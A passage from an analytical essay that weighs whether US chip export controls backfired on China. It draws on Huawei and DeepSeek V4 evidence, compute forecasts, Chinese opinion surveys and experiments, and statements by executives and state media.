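These figures measure who sells chips in China, not how much computing power Chinese buyers get. If a cloud company wants ten Nvidia processors but has to take ten weaker ones from Huawei, Huawei's revenue rises and the cloud company gets less capacity. Scarcity also increases revenue by pushing up prices. The price of the 950PR reportedly rose by about 20 percent because of strong demand. Tom's Hardware attributed Huawei's momentum to "the simple absence of alternatives". Beijing contributed to that absence, along with Washington, by telling Chinese technology companies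 to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad.

In June 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, endorsed something close to the backfire claim. Tom's Hardware reported that when an interviewer asked how Huawei had come up with a new chip design called LogicFolding, Xu said the company would not have done such a thing if the United States had not forced it to, and thanked the Americans for "enabling our country's semiconductor industry chain to truly grow". A few weeks earlier Huawei had announced a way of making semiconductors that could get around its lack of the most advanced equipment, according to Dawn's *Huawei sidesteps US chip sanctions* (2026).

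Lu Feng, a professor at Peking University, gives the reasoning behind such thanks in *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*. He argues that China needs a closed domestic supply chain in which Chinese companies buy from and sell to each other, and that US controls make it easier for them to decide to do so. A new chipmaker or toolmaker improves by working through faults with its customers, but few customers will put up with faults while they can buy a proven foreign product. Once they can no longer buy it, they have little choice. This mechanism is sound, and it is the best reason to take the backfire claim seriously.

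Xu is also a better witness than most, because he knows what Huawei's suppliers could do in 2019 and what they can do now. But he sells the chips, and it helps his business if people believe sanctions made Huawei stronger. His remark, even if true, was about the supply chain. He acknowledged that Huawei was still some years behind in chip production, according to TechRadar's *Huawei's chairman officially thanks the US government*. Before the sanctions, foreign foundries made Huawei's most advanced processors. The company lost access to better chips and gained a domestic industry that makes worse ones. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much one values making chips at home, and a government that expects more sanctions will value it highly.

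A study by the US bank Morgan Stanley that drew attention in September 2026 seemed to put numbers on this effect. TechRadar's headline, *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, implied a finding about cause. The study, which the *South China Morning Post* had reported, was a count of 229 companies that went public on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. In 2022, fewer than one in ten of the new companies worked on "chokepoints", meaning technologies for which China depends on foreigners. In 2026, about one in five did, or 21 companies, 19 of them closely tied to semiconductors. The share that contributed more broadly to supply-chain self-sufficiency rose from 41 to around 60 percent.

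The count shows where investors' money went, but it doesn't estimate where the money would have gone without the controls. *Star Market at 7* (Zhang Shidong, 2026) describes the Star Market as a key part of Beijing's own drive for self-reliance, so it is a poor place to look for a neutral sample. A company that has raised money to make a missing part also has not necessarily made it.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) provides better evidence about cause. It compares Chinese companies on US control lists with similar unlisted companies, before and after the listing, to remove the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a slowdown in the Chinese economy. Listing reduced the companies' revenue, employment and assets but did not drive them out of business. Huawei's growth is therefore not typical of listed companies.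 The comparison cannot settle the effect on China as a whole, because listed companies may buy from Chinese suppliers what they can no longer buy abroad. There is some evidence that such suppliers grew and that listed companies spent more on research.

### How much of the drive is older than the controls

China was trying to replace foreign chips well before 2022, and before the Huawei listing in 2019. Its 2014 National Integrated Circuit Plan came with a $26.1 billion state investment fund and the goal of leading the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, according to Contrary Research, a US firm that studies technology companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers, puts Chinese state spending on the industry from 2014 to 2030 at well over $150 billion, according to The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication.

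Some of China's most impressive growth has been in older kinds of chips, which the 2022 rules largely left alone. Chinese capacity to make them grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and is now about half the world total, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Chinese companies buy these chips at home partly because US policy makes them fear future controls, but also for two reasons that US policy doesn't directly explain: the government presses them to, and the chips have become competitive.

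Chinese industry leaders themselves used to attribute the industry's progress to state planning that began before the sanctions. In May 2021 Ye Tianchun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told the trade newspaper *China Electronics News* that the industry had been in something close to shock ten years earlier, and that foreigners could no longer choke it to death. He credited the long-term science plans and state projects of the previous three five-year plans. Washington had already cut Huawei off from foreign foundries by then, but nearly all of the roughly 15 years of work he described came before the sanctions.

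The controls did not start this drive, but they probably sped up parts of it. In *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, Khalid (2026) cites a May 2026 CSIS assessment, which found that Beijing put more state-backed money into the industry after each tightening of the controls. He also accepts that the controls delayed China's access to the most advanced production by several years. Both can be true because the controls affect companies differently. When SMIC cannot buy the best foreign machines, Chinese toolmakers benefit, but SMIC has to make chips with worse equipment.

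The history of solar panels and electric cars suggests that China would not have been content to keep buying chips from abroad even without export controls, as people who say the controls backfired usually assume. In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, CSIS points out that China rose in both industries without facing such controls. Tesla did much to build up Chinese suppliers, which now also sell to its competitors, and most of its early Chinese employees reportedly went to work for Chinese rivals. CSIS does not claim that export controls would definitely have prevented this.

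Emily Harding, also of CSIS, said in November 2026 that some US policymakers felt misled by the argument that selling chips to China would hold back China's own industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US research organisation, told The Cipher Brief that expecting China to stay dependent indefinitely was never realistic. If he is right, 70 is a better guess than 55 for the missing number in the invented example, at least for the years so far. An unrestricted China would have had the same ambitions, much of the same state money and the best foreign machines.

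### DeepSeek V4 on Huawei chips

DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, combined the two parts of the Chinese argument, as a Chinese model that ran on Chinese chips. Its predecessor V3 had used American chips. Huawei announced support for V4 on the day of its release. DeepSeek had given Huawei's engineers early access so that they could tune the model to Huawei's processors, but had not offered the same to Nvidia or AMD, the other large US designer of AI chips.

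But running a model is easier than training it. A company can spread its users' requests over many separate groups of chips, and if one group fails, the rest carry on. To train a large model, thousands of chips must work in step for weeks, constantly exchanging results, so slow connections or unreliable parts do much more damage. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reports that V4 was still trained on Nvidia chips. AI Proem's *What DeepSeek V4 means for Huawei and Nvidia* is more cautious, noting that DeepSeek did not disclose which chips it used and that Huawei claimed credit for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version.

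Since then, Chinese engineers have moved some training to Huawei hardware. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports using a large Huawei system to post-train DeepSeek's V4 models, adjusting all of their parameters. Post-training, the final tuning stage, was a tiny part of V3's reported cost.

Software is another obstacle. Nvidia's chips have a mature set of programs that most AI engineers already know. Huawei's version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, is separate software that replaces large parts of the original. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend processors, reports that its features only partly match those available on Nvidia chips and vary by release.

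DeepSeek was open about the shortage of Chinese chips. It warned that V4's capacity might be limited until Huawei shipped its 950PR systems in volume in the second half of the year, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek also expected to cut the price of V4-Pro, the larger version, once Huawei's production grew. V4-Flash already cost only $0.28 per million output tokens.

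The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government, which imposed the controls, tested V4 on nine benchmarks in fields from cybersecurity to mathematics. It found V4 the most capable Chinese model so far and about eight months behind the leading American ones. V4 was cheaper to run than the most cost-competitive US model on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

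V4 strengthens, in one respect, the claim that the controls failed. A Chinese company can now offer a model less than a year behind the frontier on processors that Washington cannot withhold. But V4 does little to support the claim that the controls backfired, because the hardest part of the work probably still depended on Nvidia. Amodei had predicted that by 2026 or 2027 chips would decide whether China could build the most advanced models. So far Chinese laboratories have stayed behind the leaders, as he expected, but they are still competing with them.

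### Foreign chips and domestic limits

Some of what looks like Chinese progress came from abroad. The Cipher Brief cites testimony to Congress that Huawei used shell companies to trick TSMC into making about 2 million chiplets, the pieces of silicon that go into its Ascend 910 processors. Each Ascend 910C uses two, so this was enough for about a million chips. For comparison, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in all of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025), which cites Bloomberg. Outsiders do not know how many of Huawei's existing AI chips SMIC made. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* points out that if TSMC made more of them than analysts think, SMIC is having more trouble than it appears.

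Chinese buyers have also obtained Nvidia chips illegally. In 2024 one smuggling ring reportedly bought $390 million worth of servers and sent them to China through Malaysia. Other companies rented American chips in data centres outside China, which was legal until the Commerce Department closed that loophole in November 2026, according to *Recursive Self-Denial* by Rhodium Group, a US research firm. China also obtained chipmaking equipment from other countries. *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission study, found that US chip exports fell after Washington imposed controls on its own, while the European Union, Japan and Singapore exported more chipmaking equipment.

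Each of these leaks supports the claim that the controls failed to keep chips out of China, but weakens the claim that they backfired. A processor from Taiwan or a server smuggled through Malaysia is hardly evidence that the controls led China to develop its own.

Lithography is still the main limit on chip production in China. SMIC makes the 950PR without extreme ultraviolet machines, and its yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work, is far lower than TSMC's. Tom's Hardware reports that JP Morgan estimated an Ascend processor takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. SMIC aims to increase its advanced capacity fivefold in two years, but low yields would offset part of the gain.

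Memory is the other bottleneck. Huawei says it has developed its own high-bandwidth memory with CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, but it is unclear how fast CXMT can produce it. To make up for weaker processors, Huawei links 384 of them into one system, which uses nearly four times as much electricity as a comparable Nvidia system. China has plenty of electricity, so this approach is more reasonable there than elsewhere, but it also requires many more chips, which China is short of.

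### Why the measurements disagree

China has almost caught up with the United States by some measures but is far behind and falling further behind by others. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that Nvidia's best chips had five to eight times the power of Huawei's and thought the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compared China with the G7 countries and their partners at each level of the industry. It rated the two sides equal in AI models, China ahead in energy and raw materials, and the G7 group dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing.

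These findings are compatible because a model's score rises slowly with more compute, so a large difference in compute can produce a small difference in scores. The percentage gap also depends on the test. If two models answer nearly every question correctly, the gap will be tiny, however much they differ on harder work.

Followers also benefit from waiting. If the cost of training a model of a given quality falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a laboratory that waits eight months needs only about 40 percent of the original computing power to get the same result. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that China would therefore probably remain a "fast follower" as long as the United States kept its lead in compute.

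If the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls fourfold each year, a twentyfold shortage, the figure in the minutes of Liang's investor meeting, would correspond to a lag of a little over two years. CAISI found a lag of only eight months, and Liang reportedly spoke of 12 to 18. Chinese laboratories may have shortened the lag through unusually good methods or by training on the answers of American models. American companies also use much of their computing power to serve customers, so their advantage in training may be smaller than their total stock of chips suggests.

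Chips are also hard to compare. Feith considered the 950PR still inferior to Nvidia's H100 from 2022, whereas Tom's Hardware placed it between the H100 and the later H200. An estimate that it outperforms the H20 by 2.8 times is hard to check because it involves calculations with 4-bit numbers, which Nvidia's chips of that generation do not handle natively. ChinaTalk published a forecast that China would not match the H100 until late 2027, when Nvidia's newest chip would have 26 times the performance of Huawei's. These figures are for single chips, so they don't account for Huawei's ability to link many together or its difficulty in making enough of them.

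The chip controls affect a country's total computing power more directly than they affect its models' benchmark scores. The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, according to China Money Network (2026), which summarises a Fox News report. Total compute determines how many experiments a country's laboratories can run and how many users they can serve, and a model's benchmark score measures neither. A Chinese model that nearly matches an American one does not show that the controls left China with more computing power, and no estimate of total compute suggests that they did.

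### Whether they could backfire later

The backfire claim may still come true, since a country that loses access to good foreign chips for ten years could end up with a better chip industry of its own. One way to examine this is Rhodium Group's December 2026 estimate of how many times larger the computing power installed in the United States in 2030 would be than the total available to Chinese companies. Rhodium considered a looser US policy, which would let Chinese companies rent American chips through US cloud providers, and a stricter one, with strong enforcement against smuggling and rental and no more H200 licences. It also varied how fast China's own chip production grows.

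| US lead in compute in 2030 | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser US policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter US policy | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given growth in Chinese output, the stricter policy leaves China further behind. The backfire claim therefore depends on strictness itself causing the quick growth, and on Chinese output growing slowly under the looser policy. Huang and others in the industry argue that tighter controls speed up self-reliance. But even if they are entirely right, the US lead in 2030 would be five times under either policy, and China would have been much further behind in the meantime under the stricter one. Rhodium puts the US lead in 2027 at 12 times under the stricter policy and 7 times under the looser one.

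After 2030 the comparison could turn in China's favour, because it would then own factories it might not otherwise have built. This is the most defensible form of the backfire claim, but it is a forecast, and the commentators who make the claim usually present it as something that has already happened. The record so far fits the more modest conclusion of Wessner (2026), who argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China's progress but cannot by themselves secure lasting American leadership.

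### A Chinese commentary, step by step

Qiu Lin, a columnist on the Chinese financial website CNFOL, made a typical version of the backfire claim in a commentary of 14 July 2026. Its title translates roughly as "Americans never expected that chip export limits on China would backfire". Qiu has no official standing but brings together many of the arguments in circulation.

Washington keeps tightening the rules, most recently to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through their foreign subsidiaries. Qiu takes this as proof that the blockade has fallen short. That is partly right, since there is little reason to close a gap that no one is using, but governments also repair policies that work. Chinese companies wanted American chips badly enough to buy them abroad. When the Commerce Department moved to close the gap, China's Ministry of Commerce complained of severe harm to Chinese companies'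 rights, as Caixin's *Business Brief (June 5)* (2026) reported. The ministry would have had little to complain about if the chips no longer mattered.

Yet Qiu next argues that China does not need Nvidia's chips. Qiu writes that when Washington relaxed its rules on Nvidia sales, the Chinese market showed little interest, and an American headline described Beijing as politely declining because it no longer needed the chips. Qiu then admits that Nvidia's products remain popular. The weak response came at least partly from Beijing's instructions to Chinese companies, so it is better evidence of government policy than of what engineers would choose.

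Qiu reports that China's self-sufficiency in chips was 28.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026, up 4.2 percentage points in a year, and that Chinese companies' share of world production capacity rose from 3 percent in 2020 to 28 percent in 2025. If the first figure is right, China still gets more than 70 percent of its chips from foreign companies, while Ren Zhengfei's target was over 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2028. The capacity figure is hard to interpret because Qiu does not specify which chips it covers, and a ninefold rise in five years seems too large for an industry that had been expanding quickly since 2014. Neither figure comes with an estimate of what would have happened without the controls. If the figures can be trusted, they support the claim that the controls failed, but not the claim in Qiu's title.

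Qiu relies on Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, to argue that the growth shows the controls backfired. Gates told CNN in May 2025 that US bans had forced China to go full speed in chipmaking and everything else, and Qiu says the data for 2026 prove Gates right. But the data would look much the same if China had already been going nearly full speed, and Gates was giving an opinion about the bans' effect, not measuring it.

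Qiu concedes that the controls make it harder for Chinese companies to get advanced AI chips in the short term, but concludes that China is turning from a follower into a rule-maker in AI computing. Earlier in the piece, Qiu cited Meta renting out spare computing capacity as a sign that AI is a bubble. If it is, China would gain little from making the rules.

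## Whether the story raised confidence, and whose

Qiu's commentary could have an effect even if it was wrong, because Beijing might bargain harder if enough people in China believed that the controls had backfired. But the effect depends on who believed it. A confident public can make it harder for a government to back down, but engineers and executives choose which chips to buy, and they know how well the domestic ones work. Leaders set policy, and outsiders rarely learn what they privately think.

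The public, executives and leaders each need separate evidence, because confidence in one group is a poor guide to confidence in the others. To establish that the story raised public confidence, pollsters would have to ask similar samples the same question before and after an event such as DeepSeek's success, or show the story to only some respondents and compare their answers with the rest. Executives' remarks are most useful when they could hurt the executives' own business. For leaders, the best evidence is a decision with serious drawbacks that makes sense only if they hold a particular belief.

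### A public that was already confident

Chinese survey respondents tend to be optimistic about their country. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, 2025) reports on a poll by two US organisations, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center, from 25 April to 16 June 2025. The poll found the public confident in China's future influence and economic standing. OPB, a US public broadcaster, reported in *Chinese public is divided over whether to seek global dominance* (2025) that 97 percent of Chinese people thought their country was in at least a somewhat strong position in the world.

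The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing asked more about technology in an online survey of 2,000 adults, conducted in July and September 2025 and described in its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025). More than 80 percent said China's global influence had risen over the past five years. Respondents expected the greatest gains over the next ten years in military strength and technological innovation, and people under 45 were the most hopeful. Respondents could agree with more than one statement about US strategy, and 78.84 percent agreed that Washington was "attempting to contain China's development and rise". Most respondents therefore agreed with Xi's March 2023 description, though the survey cannot show whether they got it from him.

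About 44 percent of the same people rated "technological blockade and decoupling against China" as a fairly high or very high threat, even though more than two-thirds judged China's technological security positively. Respondents still ranked the United States as the most influential country in the world.

These figures show that confidence was high in 2025, but not that the chip story raised it. More than 70 percent of CISS's respondents considered China safe in the world in both 2024 and 2025, although DeepSeek's success came between the two surveys. But a question about safety could easily miss a change in how people felt about technology. There is also evidence that confidence was high long before the Mate 60. Princeton University's lecture announcement *Triumphalism and the Inconvenient Truth* (2023) mentions a 2020 survey and a 2021 experiment that found the Chinese public greatly overestimated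 China's standing in the world.

None of these surveys asked whether the export controls had helped China. The nearest question comes from a later survey by the Carter Center and Emory University. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade*, questioned 2,506 adults between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026, using quotas to match the population by age, gender and region. They asked how China should respond to continued US restrictions on chip exports:

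| Preferred response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Restrict exports of rare earths | 40% |
| Invest more in China's chip industry | 35% |
| Get around the restrictions through third countries | 21% |
| Negotiate directly with the United States | 4% |

Rare earths are metals that many electronic products and weapons need, and China dominates their supply. Zeller and colleagues thought people preferred this response because it had worked in 2025 and because they were frustrated with US economic policy. The answers don't fit well with a belief that the controls were helping China. Someone who believed that would have little reason to punish Washington for them, and the fifth of respondents who wanted to get around the restrictions presumably thought foreign chips were still worth having. But people may want to retaliate for other reasons, and when CISS asked supporters of trade countermeasures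 for theirs, the most common was national dignity.

The public's confidence also had limits. In the Carter Center survey, 49 percent expected China's economy to keep growing if both sides kept high tariffs, but most of them expected slow growth, and 27 percent expected a slow decline. Only 5 percent thought China would end up making great concessions to the United States, and 62 percent supported retaliation in a trade war even if it hurt China's own economy. That looks more like a willingness to bear costs than a belief that there would be none. (People in China may also hesitate to give a stranger a gloomy answer about their country, which would make all these surveys look more optimistic.)

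### How news of US pressure changes opinions

Experiments can come closer to identifying causes. Steinberg and Tan ran three online experiments in China for *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2022), with about 3,000 people each, in April 2019, July and August 2019, and April and May 2021. They reminded some respondents, chosen at random, that the United States had raised trade barriers, then asked everyone a question about Chinese trade policy. Answers ranged from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more open trade. In the first experiment, people without a reminder averaged 6.6, and the reminder lowered this by about two-thirds of a point. It also raised the share who wanted more protection from 13 to 26 percent.

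In 2019 they ran the same kind of test about technology. People who had just read about US restrictions on high-technology products were much less likely to favour technology cooperation with foreign firms.

Real events seem to have had a larger effect than reminders. Between the first two surveys, Washington raised tariffs sharply and put Huawei on the Entity List. Support for open trade then fell by about two points, even among people who received no reminder. Steinberg and Tan could not rule out hidden differences between the two samples. But they found little evidence that state propaganda explained their results, since heavy news consumers mostly reacted like everyone else. US pressure can apparently turn people towards self-reliance without a story about a Chinese breakthrough.

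In a more recent experiment, described in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) reminded internet users either of US sanctions on Chinese technology companies or of the two countries' rivalry in AI. Both reminders made people, especially men and university graduates, more willing to share personal data with private companies. They also strengthened the belief that data helps Chinese companies compete in AI. Lee and colleagues think nationalism is the likely explanation.

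CISS varied the tone of news about trade with the United States. People who read no reports gave the United States an average score of 40.67 out of 100. Negative reports lowered the score to 35.27, while positive ones raised it to 48.05 and neutral ones to 49.82. Chinese opinion of the United States therefore moves quite easily in both directions. Haifeng Huang reports in *How Information Bubble Drives the Chinese Public’s Views of China’s Global Standing* that accurate information also moderated people's political attitudes in the 2021 experiment on China's standing.

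These experiments tested reactions to American conduct or to facts about China's reputation. None gave people an account of Huawei or DeepSeek overcoming the controls and then measured their confidence. They make it plausible that such an account would have an effect, but they can't show how large or lasting it would be.

### What studies of the coverage can show

*Pride and Patriotism* (Guo, Wang and Xia, 2026) closely compares coverage of the technology conflict in the *New York Times* and *China Daily*. It finds that opinion writers in both newspapers disguised strongly political narratives by writing about moral and social progress. But *China Daily* is published in English and has many foreign readers, so its coverage is a poor guide to what most Chinese people read, let alone believe.

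In *Techno-Nationalism*, Xiaotong Wu (2024) tried to measure how the public responded to state television's Weibo posts. Wu planned to cover two satellite launches and a 3 September 2023 post about Huawei's new phone. In it, the broadcaster asked whether China had made a key breakthrough in high-end chips and showed a presenter and three technology bloggers taking the phone apart. Wu counted comments, reposts and likes as signs of public opinion, and concluded that nationalist stories about technology had a significant effect on all three.

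The study cannot support this conclusion. Its results section replaces the Huawei post with one about the C919, a Chinese airliner, without explaining why, so the only case about chips has no result. Three posts are also far too few for the statistical method Wu used, and all of them praised national achievements, which left no ordinary post for comparison. The airliner post received 8,438 likes, compared with 3,029 and 5,349 for the two satellite posts, but this might mean only that more people are interested in airliners.

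In the Chinese study *The Discourse Representation, Social Impact and Value Guidance of Current Technological Nationalism*, Zhang, Yu and Jian (2025) combined case studies, including the sanctions on Huawei, with an analysis of the emotions in social media posts. They found national pride mixed with anxiety about technology. Some users played down foreign progress and exaggerated China's, and some took self-reliance to mean doing everything without foreign help. Zhang and colleagues also thought young people who had never known a poor China underestimated how hard technological progress is.

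They acknowledge, however, that they have no empirical research on the attitudes of different social groups. Their study, like the other two, examines what people publish and how they frame it. A person can share a triumphant post for fun or out of annoyance with Washington without changing their estimate of China's chip industry.

Fieldwork gives a better idea of how pride and anxiety can go together. In an essay for 360info, the anthropologist Jun Zhang describes educated professionals in southern China who had spent years working with factories that did low-paid assembly. One was an engineer who sold machinery for a European company and saw that the key technologies were "in foreign hands". They wanted China to control its own technology because they had seen how little the country earned without that control. Zhang argues that their support for Huawei therefore came from more than propaganda.

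### What engineers and executives said

The clearest evidence that DeepSeek raised confidence comes from business. Li Yuan (2025) interviewed more than a dozen Chinese technology executives and investors in late 2025 for the *New York Times* column *China Is Feeling Strong and Senses an American Retreat*. They said they were more optimistic than at any time in the previous four years, although they admitted that the economy was sluggish and competition was cutting into their profits. Li Yuan traces the change to DeepSeek's success in January 2025. The founder of an AI start-up in Shanghai said that bankers who had wanted to see him a year earlier were now too busy with share offerings to meet.

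A few weeks later, several of China's leading AI researchers sounded much less confident. They met in Beijing on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a conference organised by Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). One question was how likely a Chinese company was to overtake the American leaders within three to five years. Justin Lin, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance at "below 20 percent" and called even 20 percent very optimistic, according to John Liu's CNN report *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*.

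Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening, even though China's recent open models suggested otherwise. Speakers blamed limited computing capacity and US export controls. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that US computing infrastructure is 10 to 100 times larger, which forces Chinese companies to concentrate on their current projects. Liang Wenfeng made a similar complaint about chips in 2024.

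The researchers may have had a motive to sound pessimistic. The month before, Donald Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies also needed Beijing's consent to buy them. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) cites an analyst who suggested that the speakers were lobbying for that consent. But Tang, a founder of Zhipu, also had a strong reason to sound confident, because the company had just sold shares to the public. He took a risk by telling new shareholders that his American competitors might be pulling away, so his warning deserves some weight.

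Li Yuan's executives and the AGI-Next speakers do not necessarily disagree, because Chinese companies can have better prospects than before and still expect to remain behind US laboratories. The executives were comparing 2025 with their own bad years after 2021, while Lin was comparing Chinese laboratories with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Ren Zhengfei's two audiences

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, made his best-known assurance at Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs on 17 February 2025. Six founders spoke, while others, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, listened. Ren told Xi that worries about China's "lack of core and soul" had eased, Brenda Goh of Reuters reported, citing *People's Daily*. The phrase goes back to a former technology minister in 1999, who meant computer chips by "core" and operating systems by "soul". Ren added that he firmly believed "a greater China will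 rise faster".

*People's Daily* published these remarks four days after the meeting. By then, a much darker version of his speech had circulated on Chinese social media. In this apparent leak, which remains unconfirmed, Ren called the technology sector's successes "superficial" and the next five years a "window of life and death", according to Trivium China's *Huawei founder says China tech sector in danger* (2025). He could have said both, since his worry may have eased without going away. If the leak was genuine, the official version left out the remarks that Beijing would least want foreigners to read.

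Ren was more candid in an interview that *People's Daily* printed on its front page on 10 June 2025. He said the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that its individual chips were still a generation behind American ones. But he also said worries about chips were unnecessary, because stacking chips and linking many together gave results as good as the best in the world. In *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, which translates the interview, Schneider (2025) wonders how to reconcile these statements. They can both be true of the same equipment if the buyer accepts the extra cost and electricity use.

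Schneider thinks Huawei and the Chinese government had good reasons to understate their abilities. The US government had warned in May that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US rules. It might also ease controls on chipmaking technology if it thought China was not much of a threat. Ren's reassurance was useful too, because Huawei's customers needed to believe its systems would do the job. The interview is therefore not very good evidence of what Ren privately thought. Huawei's spending is more informative. Ren said the company put about 60 billion yuan a year into basic research without performance targets, and that China would otherwise "never catch up with the U.S."

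*China Daily* presented the interview as good news under the headline *Huawei founder remains optimistic despite US curbs* (Ma, 2025), although the article included Ren's admission about the chips.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, people who worked with Huawei's AI processors repeatedly described them as roughly two generations behind the leading foreign chips, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). A "generation" has no fixed length and the speakers were different, so this does not prove that the gap had doubled since Ren's interview. But users who had found ways to work around the shortage still considered it real.

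### The *Global Times* on a lasting gap

By late 2026 even the *Global Times* was printing such doubts. On 30 November, two weeks after Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, it published *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, by its reporter Tao Mingyang (2026). The headline is reassuring, but the line below it says that training the most advanced models "faces challenges", and the opening paragraph says tighter controls could partly limit China's access to computing power.

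Tao then cites a report by the US broadcaster CNBC that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could widen through 2027. The paper often mocks such forecasts, but here the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang tells Tao that the gap "could persist for quite some time". He attributes it to the high cost of building large groups of chips for training, and does not blame the US controls. Later he names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck.

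The rest of the article promotes Chinese alternatives, mainly for running existing models. Xiang suggests that China could match or beat the United States at making useful AI cheap and widely available. Another analyst, Ma Jihua, says a long halt in shipments of Nvidia's H200 could speed up the move to domestic chips. People who say the controls backfired usually cite this mechanism, but Ma presents it only as a possibility. He also says that companies that had planned to use the H200 would have to revise their plans, which is a drawback of the controls.

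The article's evidence of industrial progress is uneven. SMIC's monthly capacity had grown by about 10 percent in a year, to 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers, but this total includes older kinds of chips and is a weak measure of the supply of AI processors. One supplier's advanced wafers were only entering production and market testing. The estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by June supports Xiang's argument about wide use better than it supports any claim about chips.

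In March 2025 the same newspaper wrote that US blockades had "repeatedly backfired". Tao's article does not make that claim. It presents the contest as one to spread affordable models rather than build the best ones, which would make a lasting gap at the frontier matter less. One article does not prove that the newspaper has changed its line, but it shows that an outlet known for boasting could promote Chinese chips without claiming that the controls had failed.

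### Official unease about boasting

Some people close to the authorities wanted less triumphalism. The Zhejiang propaganda department had already warned against it in its essay on DeepSeek. Zhang and colleagues, whose work had support from a major Ministry of Education research programme, criticised headlines like "China's new technology has Americans panicking". They said such articles misled Chinese readers and gave US politicians a justification for containing China. They urged journalists to report achievements without exaggeration or excessive modesty, and asked platforms to limit, block or delete irrational nationalist posts about technology.

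Schneider believes Chinese officials learned to fear provoking Washington from the foreign backlash against the open ambitions of Made in China 2025, an industrial plan. Propaganda also carries a domestic risk, according to Haifeng Huang, because it can raise expectations so high that people feel let down when they learn more. Ren told *People's Daily* that Huawei still received too much praise.

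But Zhang and colleagues recommended controls on boasting and do not show that the authorities adopted them. There is also evidence of pressure to sound optimistic. Li Yuan interviewed an economist in Hong Kong whom Beijing had warned not to speak ill of the economy, and found that state media eagerly repeated foreigners' praise of Chinese technology. Goh reported that officials tightly controlled public discussion of Xi's meeting with the entrepreneurs. If the authorities discourage both gloom and excessive pride, the opinions that reach the public will be mildly optimistic and reveal little about what people think in private.

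### What leaders said and what they paid for

Chinese leaders sounded confident about the wider contest with the United States. Trump's new national security strategy called China a "near peer". According to Li Yuan, an official research centre on Xi's diplomatic thought took the phrase in December 2025 as a "painful" admission that earlier US strategies had failed. China Leadership Monitor reports that most Chinese observers think the United States is in relative decline, and a think tank under the Ministry of State Security has declared that the US-led liberal order has already collapsed. These beliefs are about much more than chips, so Beijing's confidence would not have depended on Huawei or DeepSeek.

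Xi had also linked foreign pressure to self-reliance well before the Mate 60. In a 2018 speech quoted by Steinberg and Tan, he said that unilateralism and protectionism were "forcing us to adopt a self-reliant approach". He was describing self-reliance as a necessity, which does not imply that the pressure was good for China.

Business confidence had been weak since the regulatory crackdowns of 2021 when Xi Jinping met entrepreneurs in February 2025. In the official account, Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), he promised that the party's basic policies towards private business "cannot and will not be changed". China Policy's *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise* (2025) argues that Xi hoped to use DeepSeek's success and other good news to restore business confidence. The meeting is sometimes taken as a sign of new confidence, but if that argument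 is right, the leadership evidently thought business confidence was still too low and was using the story to raise it.

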